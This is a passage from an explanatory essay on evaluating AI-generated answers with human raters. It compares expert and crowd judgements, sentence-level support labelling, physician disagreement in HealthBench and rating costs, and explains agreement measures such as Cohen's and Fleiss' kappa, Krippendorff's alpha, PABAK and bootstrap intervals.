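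Two years later, Xu and colleagues had specialists make the same kind of comparison. They recruited 13 through a freelancing site, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field and work experience in it. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers and were paid $3.25 per judgement, or $845 in total. Each judgement took 15 to 30 minutes, so they earned only $6.50 to $13 an hour.

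Only four of the seven fields had more than one expert, so a single person judged the answers in law, chemistry and computing. Kappa between experts was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. With just 20 questions per field, these differences could easily be due to chance. Across the four fields, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

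Xu and colleagues compared the reasons behind such choices in 50 of the experts' written explanations and 50 by crowd workers who had judged answers for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web. They noted which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations, and crowd workers in 20. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times, and crowd workers six times. Crowd workers based their choice on conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each.

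One expert marked down an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. A crowd worker could catch this error only with a source that addressed it. WebGPT's workers had documents to consult, but these covered only some of each answer. The documents helped even less with judging completeness, since a reader who knows only a few retrieved pages can't tell what those pages leave out.

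The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions and different systems, and the crowd workers' explanations were optional and about a third as long as the experts'. Experts may have mentioned accuracy more often partly because they wrote more. But length can't explain why crowd workers cited conciseness more often, so the groups probably did weigh the qualities differently, though the size of the difference is much less certain.

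Experts may also have been influenced by length, or by something that goes with it, such as completeness. Always picking the longer answer would have matched their choice 68% of the time. This is not necessarily a bias, since longer answers are often more complete, but we can't tell from the experts' preferences alone.

### What an overall preference can show

Hwang and colleagues paid their raters far better, at an average of $31 an hour. Four of the five specialists had doctorates and the other had a master's degree. Four came from computer science, and the fifth was a mathematician who had done similar rating work before. They judged reports that six systems had written on computer science questions, awarding gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time. Each set of medals gives three pairwise results: gold over silver, gold over bronze, and silver over bronze.

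Two raters gave the same result for 55.0% of pairs of reports when a tie against a win counted as a disagreement, and for 82.9% under a more lenient treatment of ties. Agreement also depended on the systems being compared. It was 73.1% when raters compared a strong system with the weakest one, but 55.3% when they compared the two strongest. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reports were about equally good, not that the raters were careless.

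Preferences are more useful when researchers average them over many questions, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Hwang and colleagues compared the medals with automated scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each report for relevance, coverage and citations. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.40 for ranking whole systems and 0.25 for single reports.

Raters consistently placed reports from one product, Elicit, lower than the automated scores did, and leaving Elicit out raised the system correlation to 0.70. The researchers had converted every report to the same format so that style wouldn't give any system an advantage. They suspect that the conversion hurt Elicit's reports, which were not designed to be read that way. With only six systems, a formatting decision that affects one of them can change how good the whole evaluation appears.

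### Rating each quality separately

In Hwang and colleagues' longer task, the raters judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations before awarding medals. This took 90 minutes per set of three reports, about twice as long as awarding medals alone.

The researchers ran the task with two levels of expertise. In the "near-expert" version, four raters each took five questions from the benchmark that fell within or close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" version, all five raters each wrote five new questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

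The table gives the share of pairs on which the automated score matched the rater's judgement. "Medals" compares each score with the rater's overall preference, and "same quality" compares it with the rater's judgement of the quality that the score measures.

| Automated score | Near experts, medals | Near experts, same quality | Deep experts, medals | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
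| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims with full support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The medals were a poor test of the automated coverage score because raters awarded them for other things besides coverage. The score matched the medals on a quarter of pairs, but it matched the raters' own view of coverage on well over half. A developer who had only the medals would conclude that the score was nearly useless.

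Separate ratings helped least with citations. The raters and the judge model had each selected which claims to check, so they were often assessing different sentences. Hwang and colleagues then gave 15 other researchers 80 claims chosen in advance. With the claims fixed, people and the judge model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim.

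Only one person rated each report in the longer task, so these figures don't show whether two people agree more about coverage than about overall quality. The CLAPNQ raters agreed on faithfulness far more often than on appropriateness, which suggests that agreement depends on which aspect of an answer people rate.

Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's medals with that expert's ratings, which showed how each one weighed the qualities. The medals from an expert they call FancyFox most closely followed that expert's ratings of relevance and coverage, while WoolyCat's followed relevance and whether claims were fully supported. Additional ratings covered organisation, flow and similar qualities, which also mattered more to some experts than to others.

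Suppose one report covers the whole question but has several weak citations, and another is narrower but well supported. A rater like FancyFox may give gold to the broad report and a rater like WoolyCat to the narrow one, even if they agree about every strength and weakness of both. Their medals would then differ although their separate ratings were the same. Each expert compared at most 30 pairs in this part of the study, so the individual profiles are rough, but they are a good reason to collect the separate ratings.

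### Making a scale easier to use

Scoring each quality requires a scale, which raters may use differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of scale ratings. The two kinds of item asked about different things, and in most scale disagreements one expert was only one level away from the others. Of the 19 complete disagreements on the scales, 12 were about two broad judgements, the total score for the evidence and the reliability of the paper.

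Raters can rely less on impression if they base scores partly on counting. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the organisers split requests of two or three sentences into short subtopics. NIST's assessors then graded documents from 0 to 4, giving a 2 for covering one subtopic, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. For a request about sport and society, an essay that covered only the social impact of sport received a 2, while a course description that also covered business, athletes' pay and the popularity of different sports received a 4.

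The same rule could work for an answer's coverage. It gives minor and major subtopics equal weight, and raters still have to decide whether a brief mention is enough, but two raters who give different scores can at least find the subtopic they disagree on.

Raters also need to know whom an answer is for. In the contest that *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* describes, each request for a report came with a few sentences about the person making it. One was from an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America, who wanted theories about how Machu Picchu was built. Eleven of the 50 main requests came in two versions with different backgrounds, because a report can be useful to one person and poor for another.

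### Why deeper expertise did not bring raters closer to the automated scores

In Hwang and colleagues' study, the average automated score agreed less with raters who knew the topic better. It matched near experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' on 57.3%, and the correlation was 0.50 for near experts and 0.25 for deep experts. One might expect the reverse, since raters who know a topic better might make fewer mistakes and so agree more with a good automated score.

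Hwang and colleagues explain the gap between judge models and deep experts by comparing a judge model to a well-read researcher from a neighbouring field. Deep experts know the literature and expect a claim to have particular support, so they can reject a citation that would satisfy a more general reader. The scoring method may add to the gap, because language models write the list of points that a report must cover. That list probably contains the points most researchers would think of, rather than those whose absence only a specialist would notice.

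A follow-up exercise gives this explanation some support. The researchers returned 151 passages to the experts who had disagreed with the judge model about their relevance, along with the model's reasons where it had given any. Experts of both kinds insisted on their own view only 15% to 17% of the time. When they didn't, near experts more often switched to the model's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Someone who wrote the question knows exactly why a passage is or isn't useful, and a good argument from a general reader doesn't change that. But the experts saw arguments only for the model's side, which may have made both groups give way too often.

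The numbers only weakly support this explanation. The near-expert figure comes from 60 pairs and the deep-expert figure from 75, so a gap of under eight points could be due to chance. The two versions also used different questions, and in the deep-expert version one rater was new and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit. Removing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement, because it had caused much of the earlier disagreement. On relevance, deep experts agreed with the automated score more often than near experts (54.7% against 43.3%). To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need both kinds of expert to rate the same reports.

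Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that deep experts are worse judges, because when a specialist and an automated score differ, the score may have missed something. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judging details that only a specialist would notice, and near experts for estimating what a general researcher would think of a report.

### Checking claims one at a time

Asking raters whether documents support each sentence of an answer breaks the judgement into pieces small enough for non-specialists. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, gave crowd workers answers to 100 Reddit questions and a few short documents for each. Three workers labelled every sentence as supported, partly supported or not supported by the documents. They also marked the supporting evidence and, in partly supported sentences,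 the words that lacked support.

All three workers chose the same label for 70% of the sentences, and exactly two agreed on about 26%. On the remaining 3.4%, all three chose different labels. Given how common each label was, three workers labelling at random would all agree on roughly 25% of sentences. The observed agreement is good for a task that needs no specialist knowledge, although only the ten people who had passed a qualifying test could take part.

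Chen and colleagues dropped sentences that received three different labels and kept the majority label for the rest. More than a quarter of the stored labels therefore had a dissenter. The marked evidence would show whether the dissenter had missed a line in the documents or had read it and found it insufficient.

Labelling each sentence for support can locate faults that a preference between answers can't. When the models worked from the same documents, 95% of WebGPT's sentences were fully supported, compared with 85% of GPT-3.5's and 61% of those from Alpaca, a small open model. All three models are long out of date, but the labels also showed that the last sentence of an answer was much less likely to be supported than the earlier ones. Closing sentences often generalise, which a reader choosing between two answers might well like.

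The labels don't measure whether the answer is any good. Chen and colleagues examined 20 questions and found that the documents people had collected for them were enough to answer only ten. Yet workers labelled 73% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote from documents of this kind as fully supported. When GPT-3.5 answered without documents, 70% of its sentences had no support in the documents Chen and colleagues checked them against, but some of those sentences were probably true.

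Specialists don't always agree on whether a source supports a statement either. Four researchers checked cited statements about human genes for *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). At least two of them judged each of 40 statements, and they agreed on 31 (77.5%). With so few statements, the true rate could be from about 63% to 88%. The researchers' instructions covered several awkward cases, such as a citation to a whole database from which the reader has to work out the fact.

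### Trained assessors at TREC

The largest collections of support labels come from NIST's trained assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 11,000 labels on 45 entries' answers to 36 queries. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, far more than the assessors could read. The organisers preferred to cover more queries, so the assessors checked only the first passage each sentence cited.

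Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences, of which one has partial support, one has full support and one has no citation. The answer has two citations to judge and three sentences, so it gets two scores:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

The sentence without a citation lowers only recall. RAGTIME used the same three labels but gave credit only for full support, because a partial label doesn't show which part of the sentence is unsupported. Under this rule, the same answer would score 1/3.

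The rules differ even more for a sentence that combines sources. Suppose a sentence gives a bridge's opening date as 1932 and its cost as six million pounds, and cites a separate document for each. Chen and colleagues' workers, who judged sentences against all the documents together, would call the sentence supported. Thakur and colleagues' assessors would see only the document with the date and call the sentence partly supported. In RAGTIME it would count as unsupported, because every cited document must support the whole sentence by itself. The sentence would therefore earn full credit, half credit or none depending on the rule, even if careful raters agreed completely about the bridge and both documents.

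Trained assessors also make mistakes. On the queries where they worked without help, they labelled 35% of sentences "no support", while GPT-4o gave that label to 18%. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 sentences where an assessor's label differed from GPT-4o's. This person's label matched the assessor's about a third of the time and GPT-4o's about half the time. These figures don't show how often two people agree in general, because every sentence in the sample was already in dispute, but some of the assessors' labels were plainly wrong.

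Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. In one case, a sentence said that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the cited passage gives both ages. In other cases, assessors accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, such as one about Swift dating Harry Styles, possibly because they remembered it from elsewhere. Making assessors mark the words that support each sentence, as Chen and colleagues did, should catch many errors of this second kind, because the passage has no supporting words to mark.

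The wording of the "no support" label may also have caused some confusion. Thakur and colleagues define it as a passage that is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence. A passage that is on the right subject but supports none of the sentence fits neither this definition nor partial support.

For 14 of the queries, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They matched it 72% of the time, compared with 56% on the 22 queries where they worked unaided. The two sets of queries were different, which may explain some of the gap, but seeing the label probably influenced the assessors. If the labels are meant to be independent human judgements, raters should enter their own before seeing a machine's.

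The number of labels needed is another problem. RAGTIME needed 25,032 judgements, each on a pair made up of a sentence and a cited document. A mistake in distributing the work left 7,961 of them undone, so the organisers had GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, make them instead. On 1,000 pairs that assessors had labelled, the model's precision and recall were both about 81%. That was close to the organisers' own agreement with the assessors on a small sample they checked by hand. They conclude that the reliability of the labels needs more study.

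### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

Physicians who graded replies for HealthBench used a narrower form. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, a reply and one criterion, such as whether the reply refers an emergency properly, and marked the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases.

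Even with medical training and a yes/no question, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If two physicians had each marked 77% of cases as met at random, matching the overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. On criteria about emergency referrals, the physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the marks came from each source. Differences between physicians, some of whom are stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some are harder to meet. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When they removed the votes of the seven physicians whose marking was most unusual, the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

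Removing harsh or lenient physicians would therefore do almost nothing to reduce disagreement. Adding physicians to each case would help more. About 94% of the cases had exactly two, so nearly every disagreement was one against one, with no majority. Supplying missing information might also help, because physicians disagreed about twice as often on conversations that lacked context or were unclearly worded.

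The data can't show whether specialists judge better within their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect, but they didn't know the physicians' specialties and had to infer them from the cases each one had received. They describe this as a weak test that could have missed a real difference, so the result isn't evidence that any doctor can assess advice on eye surgery.

### Matching the design to the purpose

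The table below estimates the work needed for 100 questions. The times and pay for specialists ($31 an hour) come from Hwang and colleagues. Those for crowd workers, who received $2.50 for an answer of about six sentences (roughly $15 an hour), come from Chen and colleagues.

| Purpose | Raters | What they produce | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank three systems | Two near experts per question | Medals, with ties allowed | About 160 hours, $4,900 |
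| Find unsupported claims in one system's short answers | Three crowd workers who have passed a test | A support label for each sentence, with the evidence marked | About 50 hours, $750 |
| Find gaps and digressions in one system's reports | Two near experts per report | A separate rating for each quality | About 100 hours, $3,100 |
| Certify one system's answers in a specialist field | Three deep experts per answer | A yes/no mark for each criterion, support labels for the main claims, and written reasons | At least 150 hours, $4,650 |

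These estimates leave out recruitment, training and pilot work. Chen and colleagues spent $5,886.60 in all, about 30% more than the pay for the main task. The last row assumes half an hour per answer, the average time Hwang and colleagues' raters spent on each report when rating it on every quality. Doctors and lawyers would charge several times $31 an hour.

When the goal is to rank systems, money is better spent on more questions than on longer rating forms. Raters should see the answers in random order and in a format that suits all of them. The results should include how close the systems are in quality, because that affects how often raters agree. Crowd workers can give the preferences if the intended users are ordinary readers and the questions need no special knowledge, but they will be less reliable when two answers differ mainly because one is wrong.

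Diagnosing a fault starts with deciding which kind to look for, because extra votes on overall quality won't explain why a system loses. To check for invented claims, raters all need the same preselected sentences and a written rule for sentences that draw on several sources. If answers wander or omit things, raters need to know who is asking and to list the parts a good answer needs before they read any answers.

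Certification requires the most expertise, and preferences are of little use for it because raters can prefer one of two answers even when both are dangerous. The experts should agree on the criteria beforehand and include questions they have written themselves. Three experts per answer guarantee a majority on each yes/no mark, but an answer with a two-to-one vote on a safety criterion should be reviewed again before it passes. The sample must also be large enough to support the claim. If the experts find no serious error in 100 randomly chosen answers, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 answers and cost three times as much.

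## Measuring how far raters agree

Measuring how often raters agree on the same items shows how much the labels depend on who did the rating, but not whether the labels are right. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that consistent raters may all be measuring the wrong thing. In Natural Questions, for instance, the raters sometimes all said that a page had no answer when it had one.

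### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items that raters gave the same label. With three or more raters, it has two versions. One counts the items on which all raters agree, and the other counts the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters call a question answerable, the item scores zero in the first version and one third in the second, so a paper needs to state which version it used.

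Both versions include agreement by luck. Two raters who each call 90% of questions answerable, choosing the questions at random, will give the same label 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It fits two raters who label the same items with categories that have no order:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products gives this figure. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected, and negative when they agree less often than that.

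Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 questions and agree on 90 in each:

| Set | Both say answerable | Both say unanswerable | Only the first rater says answerable | Only the second rater says answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the balanced set, each rater uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

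In the lopsided set, each rater says "answerable" 95 times. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The second result is informative, though people often treat it as a fault in kappa. The two raters each called five questions unanswerable, with no overlap. This gives us no evidence that they share an idea of what "unanswerable" means. It is not proof that they don't, because the set may have had no clearly unanswerable questions.

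### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of labels. If *n* raters label an item and *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on of them choose each label, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of raters who match:

P = [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Observed agreement is the average of P over all items. To get expected agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools all raters' labels, squares each label's share of the total and adds the squares. It then combines the two figures with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Because the labels are pooled, the estimate of chance agreement doesn't account for some raters being stricter than others.

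Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement compares labels on the same item, while expected disagreement compares labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For plain categories, a pair of labels counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical scale, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2021), alpha works with any number of raters, any type of scale, and sets with missing labels. It therefore suits a project in which twenty doctors each rate a different but overlapping selection of answers. On the two sets of 100 questions, alpha rounds to the same values as Cohen's kappa, 0.80 and −0.05.

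Weighted kappa, which applies to two raters and an ordered scale, gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale with linear weights, a one-point gap counts as a quarter of a full disagreement and a two-point gap as half. With quadratic weights, they count as a sixteenth and a quarter. The choice of weights changes the result, so a weighted kappa reported without them is hard to compare with others. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic ones for the same ratings of how general an issue was. On another measure, based on counts, the linear figure was higher (0.91 against 0.85), probably because squaring gives a few large gaps more weight.

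### When nearly every item gets the same label

The check of 60 items in *MARCH* is a real example of the lopsided set. Raters judged whether each long answer contained the short answers it was supposed to combine. They were unanimous on 98.3% of the items, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. They were also unanimous on 98.3% when they judged whether rewritten questions removed the ambiguity, but kappa for that task was 0.851.

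The paper mentions five raters, but these percentages fit three votes per item, or 180 votes on each question. If so, the long answers received one "no" vote. Observed agreement would then be 98.889% and expected agreement 98.895%, which puts kappa just below zero. The figures for the rewritten questions fit seven "no" votes, one on an item that the other two raters accepted and six on two items that all three rejected. Those two items would account for the whole difference between a kappa of −0.006 and one of 0.851.

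*MARCH* attributes the low figure to the dominance of one label and concludes that the raters were consistent. They were, but the sample had hardly any bad long answers, so it can't show whether the raters would have noticed one. The main text also gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same question and doesn't explain the difference.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks harms from AI through social media comments, reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 for some checks in which one of the two annotators chose the dominant label every time. Kappa is always zero in that situation because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. If one rater says "correct" every time and the other says it 60% of the time, both figures are 60%. If the other rater says it 99% of the time, both are 99% and kappa is still zero.

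Researchers often add a measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests the economic advice that language models give in India, uses PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa:

PABAK = (*k* × observed agreement − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of labels, and the formula assumes that all of them are equally likely by chance. Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement, but its estimate of that agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided, whereas kappa's rises. For two labels, the AC1 estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of ratings that use one of the labels, averaged over the raters.

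| Measure | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "answerable" | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement on "unanswerable" | 90% | 0% |

PABAK is the same for both sets, because it depends only on the percentage agreement and the number of labels. AC1 is higher for the lopsided set, even though the raters never agreed that a question was unanswerable. A high value on either measure can indicate that the raters seldom differed, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise the rare label, which is often what a benchmark requires.

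The last two rows are more informative. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items that both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the lopsided set this is 180/190 for "answerable" and 0/10 for "unanswerable". A paper with lopsided labels should give these two figures along with kappa, percentage agreement and the number of times each rater used each label. With two raters and two labels, the four counts in the original table take up no more space and let readers calculate any agreement measure.

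Better still, a team can add items likely to get the rare label, such as questions that earlier raters called unanswerable. Kappa on this enriched sample shows whether raters can recognise such items. The team should report agreement on the ordinary mix of questions separately, because the enriched sample doesn't measure it.

Percentages on their own should be read with the same caution. Rosenthal and colleagues report 88% agreement among raters on whether answers in CLAPNQ were faithful to the original passage when systems were given that passage. The reference answers averaged 3.9 on the four-point scale, and one system's answers averaged 3.7. Most of those scores must have been 4s, so much of the agreement could be due to chance.

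### Ties and rating scales

When a rating form allows ties, one rater may call a tie where another picks a winner. This is only a partial disagreement, so researchers must choose how to count it. Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement, or 82.9% when such cases get half credit.

Half credit can't explain a rise of that size, because even if every disagreement involved a tie, it would add only 22.5 points and bring the figure to 77.5%. Full credit could explain it. If full credit was used, one rater chose a tie and the other a winner for 27.9% of pairs, and they chose opposite winners for 17.1%.

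Full credit also makes chance agreement much more likely. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, two raters choosing at random would agree on 33% of pairs under the strict rule and 78% under the lenient one. The lenient rule's 82.9% is therefore not obviously better than the strict rule's 55.0%.

Ties caused most of the disagreement among doctors too. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) had two doctors compare a pair of answers to each of 400 questions from patients. For each of six criteria, such as correctness and risk of harm, the doctors could choose either answer, "tie" (equally good) or "neither" (equally bad). They differed on 1,239 of the 2,400 judgements. In 819 of these (66%), one doctor chose a tie and the other a winner. They chose opposite winners in only 138, under 6% of all judgements. The 48% agreement rate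 on its own would probably suggest much sharper conflict.

In the last batch of 100 questions in this study, the doctors agreed 81% of the time about harm and 11% of the time about efficiency, defined as giving the relevant facts without padding. They would have agreed 82% and 11% of the time by chance, so kappa is close to zero for both.

The 11% agreement expected by chance is unusually low. Two raters who used four options in the same proportions would agree by chance at least 25% of the time, so the doctors must have used the options very differently. Across all six criteria in this batch, by far the most common disagreement was one doctor choosing a tie and the other choosing the first answer. It looks as though one doctor called a tie where the other would name a winner, a difference in how they used the form as much as in what they thought of the answers.

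On a numerical scale, the equivalent choice is whether to count near misses as agreement. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, asked 15 Korean speakers to score language models' answers to questions about Korea from 1 to 5. Two people scored each answer, using a reference answer and a scoring guide. Their scores matched 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by two or more points 17.1% of the time.

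Agreement was therefore 52% counting only exact matches, or 83% counting scores within a point of each other. If the scores had been random and evenly spread, those figures would have been 20% and 52%, so both results are well above chance. Raters agreed most often about the worst answers and least often about the best. Son and colleagues averaged the scores that were a point apart and left out answers with larger gaps, so their remaining data understates how much the raters disagreed.

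Agreement within one point means little if nearly all the scores are high. In *UrduSpeech* (2026), people rated speech recordings, and 92.78% of the ratings were 4s or 5s. Two ratings drawn at random would therefore both be 4 or 5, and so within a point of each other, about 86% of the time. *UrduSpeech* describes its observed agreement of 87.67% as robust, but this is barely higher than the 86% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.141, though kappa is a harsh measure for a scale because it treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement. An alpha based on squared differences would have been fairer.

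Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although no two scores match. This doesn't matter for ranking the answers, but if the pass mark is 4, the first rater passes one answer and the second passes two.

### Agreement between written answers

Kappa measures agreement between raters who choose from a list of labels, so it can't be used to compare reference answers that two people write in their own words. Researchers often measure the overlap in wording with ROUGE-L instead. Rosenthal and colleagues report average scores, out of 1, of 0.67 for CLAPNQ, 0.48 for ASQA and 0.16 for ELI5, and present them as agreement between annotators.

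The three figures rank in the same order as the amount of text the writers shared. CLAPNQ's two annotators could copy from the same passage, and the second revised the first one's answer, so their answers were not independent. ASQA's annotators shared a list of readings, and ELI5's writers, who answered questions on Reddit, had no common text. The figures therefore don't show that CLAPNQ's annotators agreed four times as well as ELI5's writers.

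Overlap can also be misleading for a single pair of sentences. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug raises blood pressure" share four of their five words and score 0.80, though they contradict each other. "Patients' blood pressure falls when they take it" means the same as the first sentence but scores only 0.31 against it. The score also doesn't correct for chance, and any two English paragraphs will share some words in the same order.

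To measure agreement in judgement, a team has to compare what the answers contain, for example by listing the separate points in each answer and having another person match them. If one writer makes four points, another makes three, and two are the same, the F1 between them is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57. James recommends F1 for comparing the stretches of text that annotators mark, so it also works for the sentences that raters select as evidence.

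If the team already has a fixed list of nuggets, it can label each one "present" or "absent" in each written answer and use kappa after all. Kappa then depends on the list as well as on the writers. If the list is full of obvious points that everybody includes, the labels will be as lopsided as before.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

Raters can disagree about individual questions and still reach the same conclusion about which system is better. Suppose two raters each compare systems A and B on 100 questions, and each has a 60% chance of preferring A on any question, independently of the other. They will agree on about 52% of the questions, the rate expected by chance, so kappa will be around zero. Yet there is roughly a 95% chance that both will prefer A on most of the questions.

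A ranking of systems can therefore be worth keeping even if raters often disagree about individual answers, though its stability is no reason to trust their verdict on a particular answer. System-level figures are also sensitive to small changes when few systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, which form only 15 pairs, so Kendall's tau moves by 0.13 if one pair changes places.

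Averaging several people's ratings of the same item also raises reliability. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) used two separate collections of ratings of how closely pairs of words are related. With one rating per item from each collection, Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.574. With averages of 13 ratings, it was 0.940. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, predicts almost the same rise from the reliability *r* of a single rating:

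reliability of an average of *k* ratings = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* at 0.574 and *k* at 13, this gives a reliability of 0.946 for the average. Averaging does not make the individual raters agree any better, so a paper that stores averages should report both figures. A reliable average can also hide a split among raters. If half of all raters would give an answer 1 and the other half 5, a large panel will average about 3, even though no rater gave that score.

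### Margins of error and verbal labels

Agreement figures come from samples, often small ones. For Cohen's kappa on *N* items, a rough standard error is

√[observed × (1 − observed) / *N*] / (1 − expected)

For the balanced set of 100 questions, the standard error is 0.06, so the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. Halving the interval's width would take 400 questions.

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) is a good model for reporting agreement, although its subject is newspaper articles. For each pair of coders, it gives the number of articles, the percentage agreement, kappa with its interval, and AC1. One pair agreed on 75% of 40 articles, with a kappa of 0.47 and an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Another pair agreed on 95% of 40 articles, with a kappa of 0.90. This difference suggests that the first pair's articles or coding habits should be checked.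 The pooled kappa of 0.74 would not have been enough to show it.

The bootstrap is a common way to find an interval. A computer draws items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size. It recalculates the coefficient, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It should draw each item with all its labels, because labels on the same item are not independent.

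The method works poorly when a label is rare. If a single "no" explains *MARCH*'s result for long answers, that item would be missing from over a third of the new samples. In those samples, every label would be the same and kappa would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Software for Krippendorff's alpha also needs checking. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) found that a bootstrap procedure Krippendorff had recommended gave confidence intervals that were far too narrow. In one case, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found that a bootstrap that resamples the items but keeps the expected disagreement fixed performed very poorly in small samples. An alpha from 20 items is very uncertain. Krippendorff notes that alpha has no minimum sample size, but that is true of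 the calculation, not of the precision of the result.

Many papers describe the coefficient with a word, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. James points out that no such thresholds are universally accepted.

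Terms such as "moderate" also leave out most of what affects the number. The Polish coders' kappa of 0.47 is "moderate", but its interval runs from "slight" to "substantial". *RupeeBias* calls its PABAK values "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, which was meant for kappa. For the lopsided set of 100 questions, the same 200 labels give a PABAK that would count as "substantial" and a kappa that would count as "poor".

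A more useful approach, proposed in work James cites, replaces fixed thresholds with replication, in which a second group rates the same items using the same instructions. If agreement between the two groups is about as high as agreement within each, a kappa of 0.5 may be as much as the task allows. If raters agree within each group but not across groups, the members of each group probably share a habit that isn't in the written instructions.

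## Finding the causes of disagreement and reducing it

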